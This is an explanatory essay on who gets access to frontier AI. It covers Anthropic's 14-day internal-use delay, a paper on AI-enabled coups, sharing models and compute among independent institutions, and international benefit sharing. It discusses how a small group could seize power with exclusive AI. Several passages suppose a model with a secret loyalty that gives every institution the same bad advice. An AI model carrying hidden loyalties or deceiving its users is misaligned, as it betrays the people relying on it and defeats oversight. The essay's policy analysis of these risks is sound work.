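Anthropic has taken a small step to limit what insiders can do with their lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve future models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also put off pre-training its next model until at least January to work on safety and security. The waiting period limits only one use of the model and does not oblige Anthropic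 to give outsiders access any sooner. At the current rate, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 8% in 14 days, so the wait may matter mainly as a precedent for longer ones.

### Why exclusive access could allow a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power even in an established democracy. In the past, anyone attempting this needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the government running, and they could refuse. Their refusal would no longer matter if AI systems could do those jobs.

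The paper's argument about access is separate from its warnings about AI that is openly loyal to one leader and AI with secret loyalties. If only a few people had AI that was extremely good at planning, designing weapons and hacking, they could work out who would resist them, break into those people's communications and prepare for each likely response, while everyone else relied on much weaker AI to work out what was happening. Their advantage would come from the gap between their systems and everyone else's. Opponents with the same systems could look for the same weaknesses and repair them first.

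Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore propose that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions. For example, a legislature, a court or an official watchdog might have the same AI as the president. This is a much narrower aim than giving everyone access, but sharing the AI with a dozen well-chosen institutions might do more to prevent a coup than giving a billion consumers last year's model.

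Access to the same model would not give two sides equal power if one could run far more copies of it. At launch, OpenAI charged $50 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that Astra produced. At that price, a copy that wrote 50 tokens a second for a year would cost about $79,000, and ten thousand copies would cost nearly $800 million. The developer could run as many copies without paying the public price, and might have hundreds of times as many chips as the other side. Institutions that are meant to check a developer or a president would therefore need guaranteed computing power as well as access to the model.

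These institutions would also need access that nobody could cut off in a crisis. If they all used one company's API, its chief executive could disconnect them during a coup. If the model had a secret loyalty, it might give every institution the same bad advice. Buying from two or three developers would reduce both risks, which is an argument for competition. If there were only one developer, the institutions would need their own copies of the weights, and each copy would be another target for thieves.

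Giving out copies to remedy exclusive access would create another problem for a joint project. If each of World A's nine states had its own copy, the sufficient group for many uses would fall from six states to one, which would undo the rule that kept authority spread among many states.

The project could avoid this by keeping the weights together and guaranteeing each member a share of the computing power. It could also require six votes to suspend a member, so that no single government could disconnect another. Like the project's other voting rules, this one would hold only if it bound whoever had custody of the machines.

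### Whether wide access would help attackers more

The usual objection to wide access is that it also helps people who want to do harm. Suppose one person in ten million would use AI to attempt a mass killing if it made this easy enough. Among 1.2 billion users there would be 120 such people, and any one of them might cause a catastrophe. A group of 50 vetted organisations would probably contain no such people, but exclusive access might let a small group seize power.

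How serious this is depends on what the AI is used for. In cybersecurity, the tool that finds a flaw can help repair it, so defenders benefit a lot from having the tool first. In biology, a model might help someone design a dangerous virus in days, while a vaccine would take much longer to make and distribute. Early access for defenders could therefore solve much of the problem in cybersecurity but might solve little of it in biology.

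Supporters of wide access can reply that access need not be equally wide for every use. Almost everyone could use AI to write, translate, program or check a government's accounts, while only vetted institutions could use it for tasks such as developing exploits. The graded releases of 2026 are an early version of this arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models this way, which suggests that it is commercially workable.

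The reply is convincing for most uses, but the narrow functions include some that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear most. If only a developer and the agencies its government approves can use AI to find flaws in critical systems, the restriction protects the public from criminals but not from the developer or those agencies. To protect against both, access would have to extend to institutions that would oppose one another in a coup, such as a legislature's own security staff or allied governments. A developer choosing customers for a cyber defence programme has little reason to consider this, so governments would probably have to require developers to include such institutions.

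The separation between functions is also imperfect, since finding a flaw to fix it involves many of the same steps as finding one to attack. The separation lasts only until somebody publishes a comparable model. If open-weight models reached Astra's level in cybersecurity as quickly as they catch up in general performance, anyone could have its restricted functions about four months later and could cheaply remove the safeguards. Defenders would have only that long to repair the flaws the restricted model had found. A longer restriction would also require some control over open weights, which would reduce the one form of access that owners cannot take back.

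### What countries outside a joint project would receive

Most of the world's people live in countries that would have no part in building frontier AI under any of the main plans. Researchers use "benefit sharing" to mean deliberate efforts to give these countries more of what AI produces. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, access to AI systems and the money AI earns. The reasons for sharing that it covers include economic development, technological self-determination for poorer countries and the geopolitical interests of the countries that share.

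The forms of sharing affect power very differently. Money can pay for schools or clinics but gives the recipient no say over AI. Access helps people directly but lasts only as long as the owner allows. Chips and trained staff come closest to giving a country capability, though a modest national data centre would be far too small to train a frontier model. Such a centre could run open-weight models without a foreign company's permission, which may be the most realistic form of self-determination for a small country.

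In MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", the money for outsiders would come from the 10% of shares reserved for countries in good standing. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and all 184 other members of the United Nations were in good standing, they would receive $100 billion between them, or about $14 per person. The half that is split equally between countries would greatly favour small ones. Nigeria, with roughly 235 million people, would get about $1.9 billion, or $8 per person, while Tuvalu, with about 10,000, would get about $270 million, or $27,000 per person.

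These sums could be valuable to poor countries, and larger profits would increase them. But a government that depended on the payments would find it harder to criticise the project, because the members could declare that government no longer in good standing. Benefit sharing might then make outsiders richer while increasing the project's power over them.

Voluntary promises are even weaker. In February 2026, the governments at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi took note of a non-binding charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI.

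A joint project could make access to its models harder to withdraw by publishing the weights of older ones on a fixed schedule. If it released each model after a year, the best model outsiders held could, at the current rate of progress, complete tasks only about an eighth as long as the project's newest could, but nobody could take it away. The project would have to make exceptions for models that were still dangerous after a year, and those exceptions might eventually cover every model worth having. Outsiders would also need chips to run the models, so the schedule would be much more useful if the project supplied those too. A country could then use the project's newest model through the API for ordinary work and keep an older one in case the project cut it off.
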